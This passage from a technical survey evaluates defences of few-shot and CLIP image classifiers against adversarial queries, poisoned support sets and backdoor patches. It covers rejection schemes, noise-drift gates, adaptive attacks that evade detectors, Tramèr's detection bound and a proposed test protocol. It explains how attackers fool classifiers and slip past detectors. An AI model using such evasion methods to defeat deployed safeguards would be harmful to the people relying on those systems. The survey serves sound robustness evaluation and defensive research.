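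These results probably reflect a weak attack more than a robust classifier. PGD reduced undefended networks to 0% accuracy at 8/255 (about 0.03), while FGSM left this one with 35.6% at nearly ten times that strength. The paper's formula adds the perturbation to feature maps inside the network, so $\varepsilon$ may not limit the change to the image at all. At the weakest setting, 0.05, accuracy was 88.1% with and without adversarial training, the same as on clean images. Comparing ANROT-HELANet with RESISTANCE would require a test with PGD or AutoAttack at 8/255.

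### Hardening against poisoned support sets

All of these tests assumed a clean support set. Oldewage and colleagues report in their 2021 workshop paper on ASP that their form of adversarial training significantly improved robustness to both poisoned support sets and attacked queries.

Adversarial querying might also help against poisoning, at least in prototypical networks. In the lynx example, the attacker has to shift either the query's embedding or those of all five support images by just over 2. If hardening kept every permitted perturbation from moving an embedding by more than 1.5, both attacks would fail. However, adversarial training doesn't guarantee this, and Goldblum and colleagues didn't test adversarial querying on poisoned sets. Their experiment with attacked support images measured accuracy on attacked queries, which is a different problem.

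### Multi-Shield rejects images when two models disagree

A hardened classifier always gives an answer, even when an attack has fooled it. Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, add a check by zero-shot CLIP. Let $h(x, P_i)$ be CLIP's cosine similarity between the image and the text for class $i$, such as "Picture of a lynx". If the classifier has chosen class $j$, the rejection score is

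$$R(x) = \max_i h(x, P_i) - h(x, P_j)$$

Multi-Shield accepts the label if $R(x)$ is zero and rejects the image if it is positive. $R(x)$ is zero exactly when CLIP also ranks class $j$ first. Suppose an altered photograph of a lynx leads the classifier to answer "wildcat", while CLIP gives "lynx" a similarity of 0.27 and "wildcat" 0.24. $R(x)$ is then 0.03, so Multi-Shield rejects the photograph. The rule has no threshold to set, which suits few-shot tasks, where clean images are scarce. But the operator cannot control how many clean images it rejects without adding a margin that $R(x)$ must exceed for rejection.

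Villani and colleagues tested ordinary and hardened classifiers on six datasets, using AutoAttack at 8/255. They count the defence as successful on an attacked image if the system labels the image correctly or rejects it. The adaptive attack searches for a perturbation that makes the classifier and CLIP assign the same wrong label. The table shows some of the results. Oxford-IIIT Pets contains photographs of cats and dogs.

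| Classifier and dataset | Clean accuracy, alone / with Multi-Shield | Success under attack, alone | With Multi-Shield | With Multi-Shield, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 94.8% / 92.7% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 20.4% |
| Hardened, CIFAR-10 | 88.7% / 87.0% | 66.8% | 93.3% | 69.6% |
| Hardened, ImageNet | 75.1% / 67.1% | 27.0% | 89.4% | 32.5% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, Pets | 93.1% / 89.6% | 1.1% | 94.8% | 28.4% |
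| Ordinary ResNet-50, STL-10 | 97.9% / 97.2% | 0.3% | 98.8% | 61.2% |

The drop in clean accuracy is the share of clean images that the classifier labels correctly but Multi-Shield rejects. It was under one percentage point on STL-10, around two on CIFAR-10, three to four on Pets and seven to eight on ImageNet. On ImageNet, Multi-Shield therefore withheld at least one in ten of the classifier's correct labels. It also rejects some clean images that the classifier gets wrong, which is useful but gives someone more images to check.

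Against the adaptive attack, Multi-Shield improved on hardened classifiers by only 1.3 to 7.1 points. The gains for ordinary classifiers were larger but less secure than they look. AutoAttack reduces CLIP's accuracy to 0% when it targets CLIP alone, so the protection depends on how hard it is to find one perturbation that fools both models in the same way. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the system rejected just 0.4% of the adaptively attacked images and labelled 20.0% correctly. The attack evidently failed on those images, and a better search might succeed. Multi-Shield still did better than deep neural rejection, an older method that checks several layers of the classifier. On the same classifier, that method fell from 96.1% to 0.0% when the attack adapted to it.

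None of these classifiers was a few-shot model. For a new task, the user would only need to write new texts, although Villani and colleagues acknowledge that labels without meaning, such as "Class 1", give CLIP nothing useful to compare with the image. Tip-Adapter would be a poor classifier to pair with CLIP because it uses the same image encoder. A separate hardened classifier is a better choice, but it would often disagree with CLIP. If RESISTANCE labels 69% of clean queries correctly, CLIP labels 95% correctly and their errors are independent, Multi-Shield would reject about a third of clean queries, most of which RESISTANCE would have mislabeled.

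The rule might also limit the damage from a poisoned support set, because zero-shot CLIP doesn't use one. If poisoning made the classifier mislabel clean lynxes, CLIP would still recognise most of them, and the system would reject those. A sudden rise in rejections of photographs that CLIP labels "lynx" would show the operator which support images to inspect.

### False stability and gates for CLIP

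Instead of rejecting a suspicious image, a defence can try to repair it. Several recent defences for CLIP do this at test time, without retraining the model. To decide which images need repair, they add random noise and measure how far the embedding moves, a distance known as drift:

$$\tau(x) = \| f(x) - f(x + \text{noise}) \|_2$$

Under weak noise, the embeddings of attacked images move slightly less than those of clean images. This effect is called false stability, and test-time counterattack (TTC) uses it as a sign of an attack. If an image's embedding moves unusually little under noise of up to 2/255, TTC searches for a new perturbation that pushes the embedding as far as possible from its current position, to try to move it out of the wrong class.

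Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, found that the pattern reverses under stronger noise. They propose that an attack moves the embedding into a small region where weak noise can't push it out, but strong noise breaks the effect of the perturbation and the embedding jumps back towards those of clean images. A clean image's embedding moves more gradually. In support, they found that as the noise increased, the embeddings of attacked images became more like those of equally noisy clean images.

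Their gate therefore adds noise of up to 24/255 and triggers a repair if the drift exceeds 0.85. They tested it with TTC and with AOM, which averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies and moves the original embedding past that average. They attacked a large version of CLIP on eight datasets, using PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 4/255.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
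| None | 76.1% | 0.0% |
| TTC on every image | 21.3% | 70.9% |
| TTC with its weak-noise gate | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| TTC with the strong-noise gate | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| AOM on every image | 53.9% | 73.7% |
| AOM with the strong-noise gate | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The gate left 90.3% of clean images untouched, so as a detector it would have a false positive rate of nearly 10%. However, repairing a wrongly flagged image does less harm than rejecting it. With TTC, clean accuracy fell by 2.9 points, a net loss of correct labels equal to only about three in ten of the wrongly flagged images.

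Malik and colleagues needed attacked images to set the threshold, though. They chose the value with the best average of clean and attacked accuracy on the same eight datasets. They also attacked plain CLIP, so the attacker did not account for the gate or the repair.

The gate also does not work with hardened versions of CLIP, because clean and attacked images then drift by similar amounts. On the same datasets, two hardened versions kept 25.9% and 49.9% accuracy under attack. Both figures are lower than those with the gate, but hardening changes the model, so an attacker who computes gradients on it already accounts for the defence.

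Another weakness is that TTC and AOM repair every flagged image with the same strength, although the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, tested them with a smaller version of CLIP on 12 datasets. As the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, accuracy under attack fell from 23.3% to 5.5% with TTC and from 49.6% to 13.3% with AOM. ReACT-CLIP measures the drift under weak noise, $d_{\text{low}}$, and under stronger noise, $d_{\text{high}}$, and sets the strength of the repair by the relative increase:

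$$r(x) = \frac{d_{\text{high}}(x) - d_{\text{low}}(x)}{d_{\text{low}}(x)}$$

If an embedding moves by 0.2 under weak noise and by 0.5 under stronger noise, $r$ is 1.5 and the repair is strong. Accuracy under attack stayed close to 60% at all budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, and clean accuracy was 65.4%, about one point lower than with no defence.

Very weak attacks are harder to separate from clean images. A gate based only on $r$ caught 85.2% of attacks at 1/255 and left 74.2% of clean images untouched. ReACT-CLIP adds a second signal, the change in CLIP's class probabilities after mild blur, noise and other small changes to the image. This raised the two figures to 93.2% and 95.4%. Both gates caught over 99.7% of attacks at 4/255. Here too, the attacker did not adapt to the defence.

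These tests used CLIP without labelled images. The drift depends only on the image encoder, so someone using Tip-Adapter or CoOp with the same version of CLIP could probably keep the strong-noise gate's threshold. ReACT-CLIP's second signal depends on class probabilities, so it would vary with the support set. The repair may also need adjusting for Tip-Adapter, because a repaired embedding could be far from all the stored support embeddings, and the label would then depend mainly on the class texts.

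### What the protection costs

Lost accuracy matters most when attacks are rare. In the service with 100 attacks among 100,000 queries, even a small drop in clean accuracy affects thousands of images. The table applies three of the results above to that service. It compares RESISTANCE with MetaOptNet, an undefended few-shot classifier that reached 78.1% on miniImageNet 5-shot tasks in tests by Goldblum and colleagues.

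| Defence | Cost among 99,900 clean images | Successes among 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RESISTANCE, miniImageNet | about 9,300 more wrong labels | 51 |
| Multi-Shield, Pets | about 3,500 correct labels withheld | 95, or 28 if the attack adapts |
| TTC with the strong-noise gate | about 2,900 more wrong labels | 70 |

The table can't be used to rank the defences because the datasets and budgets differ. On its figures, hardening is worthwhile in this service only if a successful attack does as much harm as roughly 180 ordinary mistakes. A service that faces frequent attacks, or one where a single wrong label is dangerous, could reasonably choose hardening.

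Hardening slows training but adds no computation when the classifier is in use. Adversarial querying made each pass through the training data take 1.4 times as long for prototypical networks, 2.7 times for R2-D2 and 4.7 times for MetaOptNet. RESISTANCE took 16.9 hours to train on miniImageNet, but a version with single-step attacks took 5.3 hours and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on either clean or attacked images in 5-shot tasks. Multi-Shield adds computation during use because it runs CLIP as well as the classifier on every query. The strong-noise gate needs one extra pass through CLIP's image encoder, and only flagged images go through the slower repair, which takes ten more passes with AOM.

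## Tests against attackers who know the detector

Most of the detection rates given so far come from tests in which the attacker targeted only the classifier. These tests measure how well a detector recognises the images that one particular attack produces. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a different image that fools the classifier just as well and also evades the detector.

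A photograph of a lynx has an enormous number of altered versions within a budget of 8/255, and many of them may make the classifier answer "wildcat". PGD returns one of these, often with the same traits from photograph to photograph, such as an embedding deep inside the wrong class. A detector that flags 99.9% of the versions that fool the classifier will probably catch PGD nearly every time. But an attacker who knows the detector can use gradients to search efficiently for the other 0.1%. To stop this attacker, the detector has to flag practically every version that fools the classifier.

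A detector can perform well against one attack and poorly against another, even when neither attack is designed to evade it. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors designed for images from unfamiliar classes. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and PGD at 4/255, 12 of the 16 had AUROCs below 0.06, meaning that they nearly always scored attacked images as more typical than clean ones. A Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.9995 against PGD but 0.49 against DeepFool.

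### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded all ten detectors they took from seven papers. They distinguished three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows its design but has to build a copy from other data, and one who has the detector itself. Six of the ten detectors did much worse against strong attacks than their developers believed, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector.

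The table gives some of the results on MNIST. The last column compares the average perturbation size with the size the attack needed without a detector.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who has it | Size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | 98.5% caught | all attacks succeeded | 10% larger |
| Separate detector network | 98% caught | all attacks succeeded | 13% larger |
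| Blurring the image | 80% no longer fooled the classifier | attacks succeeded | no larger |
| Disagreement under dropout | 75% caught | 98% succeeded | 80% larger |

The blurring result suggests that Tan and colleagues' filtering test may also be vulnerable, because it too relies on a simple filter to remove the perturbation. An attacker can treat blurring as one more layer of the network and include it when calculating the perturbation.

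The dropout detector runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags images on which the answers vary. It was the hardest of the ten detectors to evade. On CIFAR-10, evading it took perturbations five times as large as before, although they were still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it failed, with the detector catching 60% of the attacks. Nearly all attacks got through once they changed what the attack was optimising, so when a detector survives one adaptive attack, the reason may be that the attack was weak.

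Against the kernel density detector on MNIST, an attacker with only 5% of the training images, none of which the defender used, still succeeded with perturbations of the same size. This suggests that hiding a distance-based detector's reference images gives little protection. That matters in few-shot tasks, where the support images may be the only thing the attacker doesn't know, especially if the classifier is built on a public version of CLIP.

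In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, including some detectors, even though the developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

Carlini and Wagner drew up rules for testing a new detector:

- Use strong iterative attacks. FGSM is acceptable as a first check but not as the only one.
- Attack the classifier and the detector together, and demonstrate that this fails.
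- Report true and false positive rates, including the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.
- Use harder datasets than MNIST, because several detectors that helped on MNIST were useless on CIFAR-10.
- Publish the code. Seven of the ten detectors came without any.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) also requires testers to attack every detector through its own score, check that the perturbations stay within the budget, and report how often the attack succeeds. Otherwise, a weak attack can make a detector look good.

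### Near-perfect detection would imply a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that rejecting attacked images and labelling them correctly are closely linked problems, although rejecting looks much easier. Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within $\varepsilon$.

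Any such system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust on the same image at distance $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker changes $x$ into $\hat{x}$, where $d(x, \hat{x}) \le \varepsilon/2$.

1. If the system labels $\hat{x}$, the new classifier uses that label. It is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
2. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, the new classifier searches for an image $x'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the system accepts, and uses the label of $x'$. The search cannot fail, because the clean image $x$ is one such image.

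The label in the second step is also correct, because the triangle inequality puts $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$:

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector for $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within $\varepsilon/2$.

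The new classifier may be too slow to use, since it has to search a region with thousands of dimensions. But it needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data rather than computation. A detector that caught nearly all attacks would therefore be a breakthrough in robust classification, which the papers on detectors do not mention.

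To compare published detectors with hardened classifiers, Tramèr used the bound

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + \text{error rate})$$

where FNR is the share of attacks that the detector misses and the error rate is that of the classifier on clean images. For 12 of 14 detectors, the published rates implied a classifier well beyond the best known at the time. Four of the 12 appeared in earlier sections.

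| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best hardened classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, $\ell_2$ of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feinman and colleagues' detector | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, $\ell_2$ of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

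The published rates could still be accurate for the attacks those papers tested. Most of the 14 papers used fixed attacks, but the implied accuracies follow only if the same rates hold for every attack within the budget.

Methods with provable guarantees give some support to the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified detector guaranteed 37% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, close to the 39% that the best certified classifier guaranteed at half that size, 4/255.

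The same comparison works for few-shot classifiers. Suppose someone adds a detector to MetaOptNet, which labels 78.1% of clean queries correctly in 5-shot tasks on miniImageNet, and reports that it catches 95% of attacks at 8/255 with a false positive rate of 5%. If that held for all attacks, a classifier with at least 68% accuracy at 4/255 would have to exist. RESISTANCE, the hardened classifier from the previous section, has about the same accuracy without any attack (68.8%) and reaches 50.5% at 8/255.

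The theorem requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. Tramèr points out that the usual measure for visible patches, the number of adjoining pixels they cover, does not satisfy it. The theorem therefore does not apply to attacks such as the patch that triggers Liu and colleagues' backdoor.

### The argument also covers altered support sets

Tramèr's proof is about the image to be classified, but it also applies to poisoning. Let $S$ be a clean support set that the detector does not flag. Suppose that a classifier that learns from any unflagged set within $\varepsilon$ of $S$ labels at least 70% of new queries correctly. An attacker replaces $S$ with $\hat{S}$, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. If the detector flags $\hat{S}$, the defender searches for an unflagged set $S'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{S}$. At least one exists, because $S$ qualifies. Any such $S'$ is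 within $\varepsilon$ of $S$, so a classifier that learns from it labels at least 70% of new queries correctly. The search doesn't use the queries, so it can run before they arrive.

How surprising that would be depends on the measure of distance. One option is the largest change to any colour value in the set. Tan and colleagues report only AUROCs for their filtering test, and Tramèr left out papers of that kind because a single AUROC gives no useful bound. An AUROC very close to 1 does give one, however. If FPR + FNR is at least $s$ at every threshold, the area above the ROC curve contains a triangle of area $s^2/2$. With an AUROC of $A$, some threshold must therefore satisfy

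$$\text{FPR} + \text{FNR} \le \sqrt{2(1-A)}$$

An AUROC of 0.999, allowing for rounding, means that the filtering test's false-positive and false-negative rates add up to at most 5.5% at the best threshold. If the test performed that well against every possible alteration up to 12/255, a slow search could undo any poisoning up to 6/255 for at least 94% of clean support sets. Yet the undefended classifiers nearly always failed on the attacked class at 3/255. This is a reason to doubt that the AUROC would hold up against a determined attacker. The evidence is weaker than it is for queries, because nobody has established how well a hardened classifier can withstand poisoned support sets.

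Another valid measure is the number of altered images, regardless of how much each one changes. Under this measure, a detector that could handle any $m$ altered images would imply a classifier that tolerates $m/2$ of them, rounded down. For five lynx photographs, handling all five would imply tolerating two, which trimming rules such as LeFCert's already guarantee. In a 1-shot task, handling the single image would imply tolerating none. A claim of near-perfect detection for a small support set is therefore not suspicious by this measure.

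### The response-profile detector under attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their response-profile detector, which scores an image by its similarities to 70 general texts, against attacks that took the detector into account. They ran the same kind of test on GeoDetect's four distance scores and made separate attacked images for each detector. The attacked classifier was zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder. Each cell gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10, then on STL-10.

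| Score | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response profile, attacker ignores it | 0.989 / 0.980 | 0.996 / 0.982 | 0.999 / 0.995 |
| Response profile | 0.824 / 0.860 | 0.786 / 0.814 | 0.769 / 0.841 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.735 / 0.776 | 0.708 / 0.749 | 0.632 / 0.690 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.741 / 0.768 | 0.699 / 0.741 | 0.640 / 0.686 |
| Kernel density | 0.728 / 0.784 | 0.687 / 0.762 | 0.651 / 0.711 |
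| LID | 0.684 / 0.670 | 0.668 / 0.648 | 0.617 / 0.627 |

On CIFAR-10, a clean image scored higher than an attacked one in about one pair in 100 when the attacker ignored the detector, and in about one pair in five when the attacker took it into account. The profile still beat the distance scores in every setting. LID came last, although it mostly held up best in GeoDetect's own adaptive test. The two tests used different tasks, but the difference in LID's results is consistent with the suspicion that GeoDetect's attack on it was weak.

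Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that the detector retains substantial discriminative ability, but they omit most of the details needed to judge the attack. They don't state what loss the attack minimised, how it balanced fooling CLIP against evading the detector, how many steps the adaptive version took, or how often it changed CLIP's label. They describe the attacker's access to CLIP but don't say whether the attacker could access the trained detector. They also don't make clear whether the attack accounted for the three shifted or blurred copies used to compute the stability features, which contributed most to detection. If the attack was poorly tuned, a better one would lower the AUROCs.

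They also do not report detection rates at a fixed false positive rate for this test. Results from their later paper suggest these rates may be low.

### Other adaptive tests from 2025 and 2026

In that later paper, Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a detector on attacks aimed at the detector itself. The detector, called the verifier, is a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the true label of images that fool the classifier. At test time, an image's score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. The threshold for each label is the 95th percentile of the scores of clean images set aside for this purpose.

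The attacker knew both networks. The table gives the results for PGD at 8/255 and for a Carlini-Wagner attack with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3.0, averaged over three training runs of a ResNet-18.

| Dataset and attack | AUROC | Caught at 1% / 5% false positives | Attacks that got past the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.791 | 21.5% / 38.8% | 57.2% |
| SVHN, PGD | 0.808 | 24.8% / 41.7% | 56.9% |
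| STL-10, PGD | 0.799 | 29.0% / 46.9% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.645 | 1.4% / 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | 0.715 | 1.6% / 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.879 | 47.2% / 62.0% | 37.6% |

Two stronger attacks related to PGD gave almost the same results as PGD, although the verifier had not seen them in training. Detectors based on confidence or on features did substantially worse than the verifier when attacked directly. But even the verifier, which was built for attackers who know the detector, missed more than half of the PGD attacks.

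On CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers), at a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught fewer Carlini-Wagner attacks than random flagging would have. The perturbation limits probably explain much of this. Changing every colour value in a 32 by 32 pixel image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of only 1.7, so the attack's limit of 3.0 allowed larger perturbations than any the verifier had trained on. In a 96 by 96 pixel STL-10 image, the same change has a length of 5.2, so 3.0 is the tighter limit.

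A few-shot user couldn't train such a verifier on the new classes, because training it used half of the training set, which is 25,000 images for CIFAR-10. Someone could perhaps train it on episodes from other classes, the way adversarial querying trains classifiers, but that is untested. The user also couldn't use class-specific thresholds, because the method uses a single threshold when a class has fewer than 20 clean images.

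Other recent tests give similar results. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) presents a detector based on inconsistencies between a network's layers. Against a white-box attack designed both to fool the classifier and to minimise the detector's score, robust accuracy was only 21 to 23% at a 5% false positive rate. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) re-examined defences against visible patches in systems that locate objects in pictures. It found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, but that defences with complex or random components held up relatively well, which is consistent with dropout's good results in 2017. But randomness makes an attack harder to optimise, so testing a random defence requires an especially careful attacker.

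Adaptive tests are becoming more common. The final evaluation in the GraphRectify paper uses only attacks that target the classifier and the detector jointly. Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing for detectors of unfamiliar images: strong attacks, realistic models and datasets, a worked-out strategy for countering the attack, and adaptive attacks. They recommend at least the first level for every new detector. They do not consider the last level an ultimate goal for this type of detector, but it is the level that matters for a detector presented as protection against attackers.

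### A few-shot defect detector on DINOv2

The closest evidence for a detector with only a few reference images comes from factory inspection. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studies a system that looks for defects in products rather than attacks. The system scores images much as GeoDetect's nearest-neighbour score does, but it uses one to eight reference images instead of a batch of 64 or 128.

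The system uses DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels or text. It stores the embedding of every small patch in a few pictures of flawless products. For each patch of a new picture, it measures the distance to the nearest stored embedding, then averages the largest 1% of these distances. A high average suggests a defect.

Khan and Krawczyk attacked this score with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, raising it for flawless products and lowering it for defective ones. They used a small network that imitates the distances, because the nearest stored patch can change abruptly as the image changes, which gives poor gradients. Across three datasets and every number of reference images tested, the AUROC fell from 0.75–0.98 to 0.21–0.34, so defective products usually scored as less anomalous than flawless ones.

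The remedy has two parts. A small network, trained on the reference images and on noisy and attacked copies of them, moves disturbed embeddings back towards the clean ones. The system also scores eight slightly shifted views of the picture and takes the median score for each patch. The table gives AUROCs with four reference images. In its last column, the attacker also accounted for both parts of the remedy.

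| Dataset | No attack | PGD | PGD, with the remedy | Adaptive attack, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 0.975 | 0.258 | 0.762 | 0.671 |
| VisA | 0.912 | 0.249 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
| MPDD | 0.787 | 0.321 | 0.594 | 0.554 |

The remedy lowered AUROC on clean images by at most about three points. It also worked better with more reference images. On MVTec-AD, the AUROC under ordinary PGD rose from 0.651 with one reference image to 0.826 with eight. Still, an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.67 is of little use to an inspector.

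On VisA, the adaptive attack did slightly less damage than the attack that ignored the remedy. An attacker who knows the remedy could still use the ordinary attack, so the adaptive attack was evidently weaker than it could have been, and 0.625 overstates how well the remedy works against such an attacker.

These AUROCs probably overstate the danger to an attack detector. Khan and Krawczyk altered both the flawless and the defective pictures, which moved the two groups' scores toward and past each other. An attacker who wants an altered lynx photograph to pass as normal can't change the clean photographs. The attack still shows that an approximate copy of a nearest-neighbour score is enough to fool a detector that uses the real one.

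### How the few-shot detectors were tested

The table compares the main tests of detectors that protect few-shot classifiers, learn from few examples, or could be used with few labelled images.

| Detector | Victim | Images available to the detector | Attacks | What the attacker knew | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering test of Tan and colleagues | Relation, cross-attention and prototypical networks | 5 per class | PGD and a Carlini-Wagner variant, on support images | Classifier and support set | None, only AUROC |
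| ProtoShotXAI | Ordinary digit classifier | 100 per prototype | FGSM | Classifier | None, only an ROC curve |
| MetaAdvDet | Ordinary classifiers | 1 or 5 examples of the new attack, plus clean images | Five attacks absent from training | Classifier | Built into a two-class output |
| PAD | Ordinary classifiers | As for MetaAdvDet | As for MetaAdvDet | Classifier | Splits each batch evenly |
| GeoDetect | CLIP, ALBEF and TCL | 64 or 128 clean images for most scores | Attacks on image and fused embeddings | Model | Set to catch 95% of attacks |
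| A4D | Four ordinary classifiers | 200 clean images | Seven attacks | Classifier | None, only AUROC |
| Response profile | Zero-shot CLIP | 70% of each dataset, with attacked copies | Five attacks | CLIP | Chosen on validation images |

Only the filtering method was tested against attacks on a few-shot classifier, and the attacker did not target the filter. PAD, GeoDetect and the response profile were each also tested against an attacker who knew the detector, but the models under attack were not few-shot classifiers. PAD had also been given labelled examples of those attacks beforehand.

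The thresholds also make results hard to compare. GeoDetect's main results use a threshold that depends on the attacked images, which an operator does not have in advance. Computing an AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. But an attacker who knows the detector only has to get the score just below the threshold in use, so the AUROC can be fairly high even if most attacks pass.

### A test that would settle a claim

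To test a detector meant to protect the wildlife survey's classifier against altered queries, the tester would first set the threshold using clean episodes from other classes, with as many images per class as the survey has, and then keep it fixed. The tester would next measure the false positive rate on the new animals, including grainy and compressed photographs. The classifier under attack should be one people would use in practice, such as Tip-Adapter, tested on both 1-shot and 5-shot tasks.

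The attacker should know the weights, the support set, the detector and the threshold. A second run could withhold the support set to measure how much keeping it secret helps the defense. This run should not replace the first, because support images can leak.

The main result is the share of correctly labelled queries for which the attack both fools the classifier and stays below the detector's threshold. *A Few Large Shifts* calls this joint success and separates it from evasion, the share of attacks that get past the detector among those that fooled the classifier. If an attacker tries 1,000 such queries, fools the classifier on 600 and gets 300 of those past the detector, evasion is 50% and joint success is 30%. An attack that concentrates on the detector might have 95% evasion but only 10% joint success, because it rarely fools the classifier. Both figures are needed to tell whether low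 joint success is due to a strong detector or a badly balanced attack.

Several checks can reveal a weak attack. An adaptive attack should never do less damage than an ordinary one. Its success rate should rise as larger changes are allowed and come close to 100% when there is no limit. An attack that uses no gradients should not outperform it. If any of these checks fails, the tester should improve the attack before drawing conclusions about the detector. Ideally, the tester is not the detector's developer, because the developer has little reason to keep trying after an attack first fails.

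A test for poisoned support sets should count each set once, however many queries the tester uses to measure the damage. The attacker optimises on separate images and succeeds if the set passes the detector and accuracy on new lynx queries falls by an amount fixed in advance. The attacks should include ASP, the swap attack and the backdoor, with one image per class altered in some tests and all five in others. The backdoor barely changes clean accuracy, so for that attack the tester would measure how often patched queries receive the attacker's label.

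The number of episodes limits what a test can establish. If none of 300 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level. Estimating a false positive rate of 1% to within about half a percentage point takes around 2,000 clean episodes. For query detectors, the tester can add up the false positive rate, the missed attacks and the classifier's errors, and compare the implied accuracy with that of a hardened few-shot classifier at half the budget. If the implied accuracy is much higher, the most likely explanation is that the attack was too weak.
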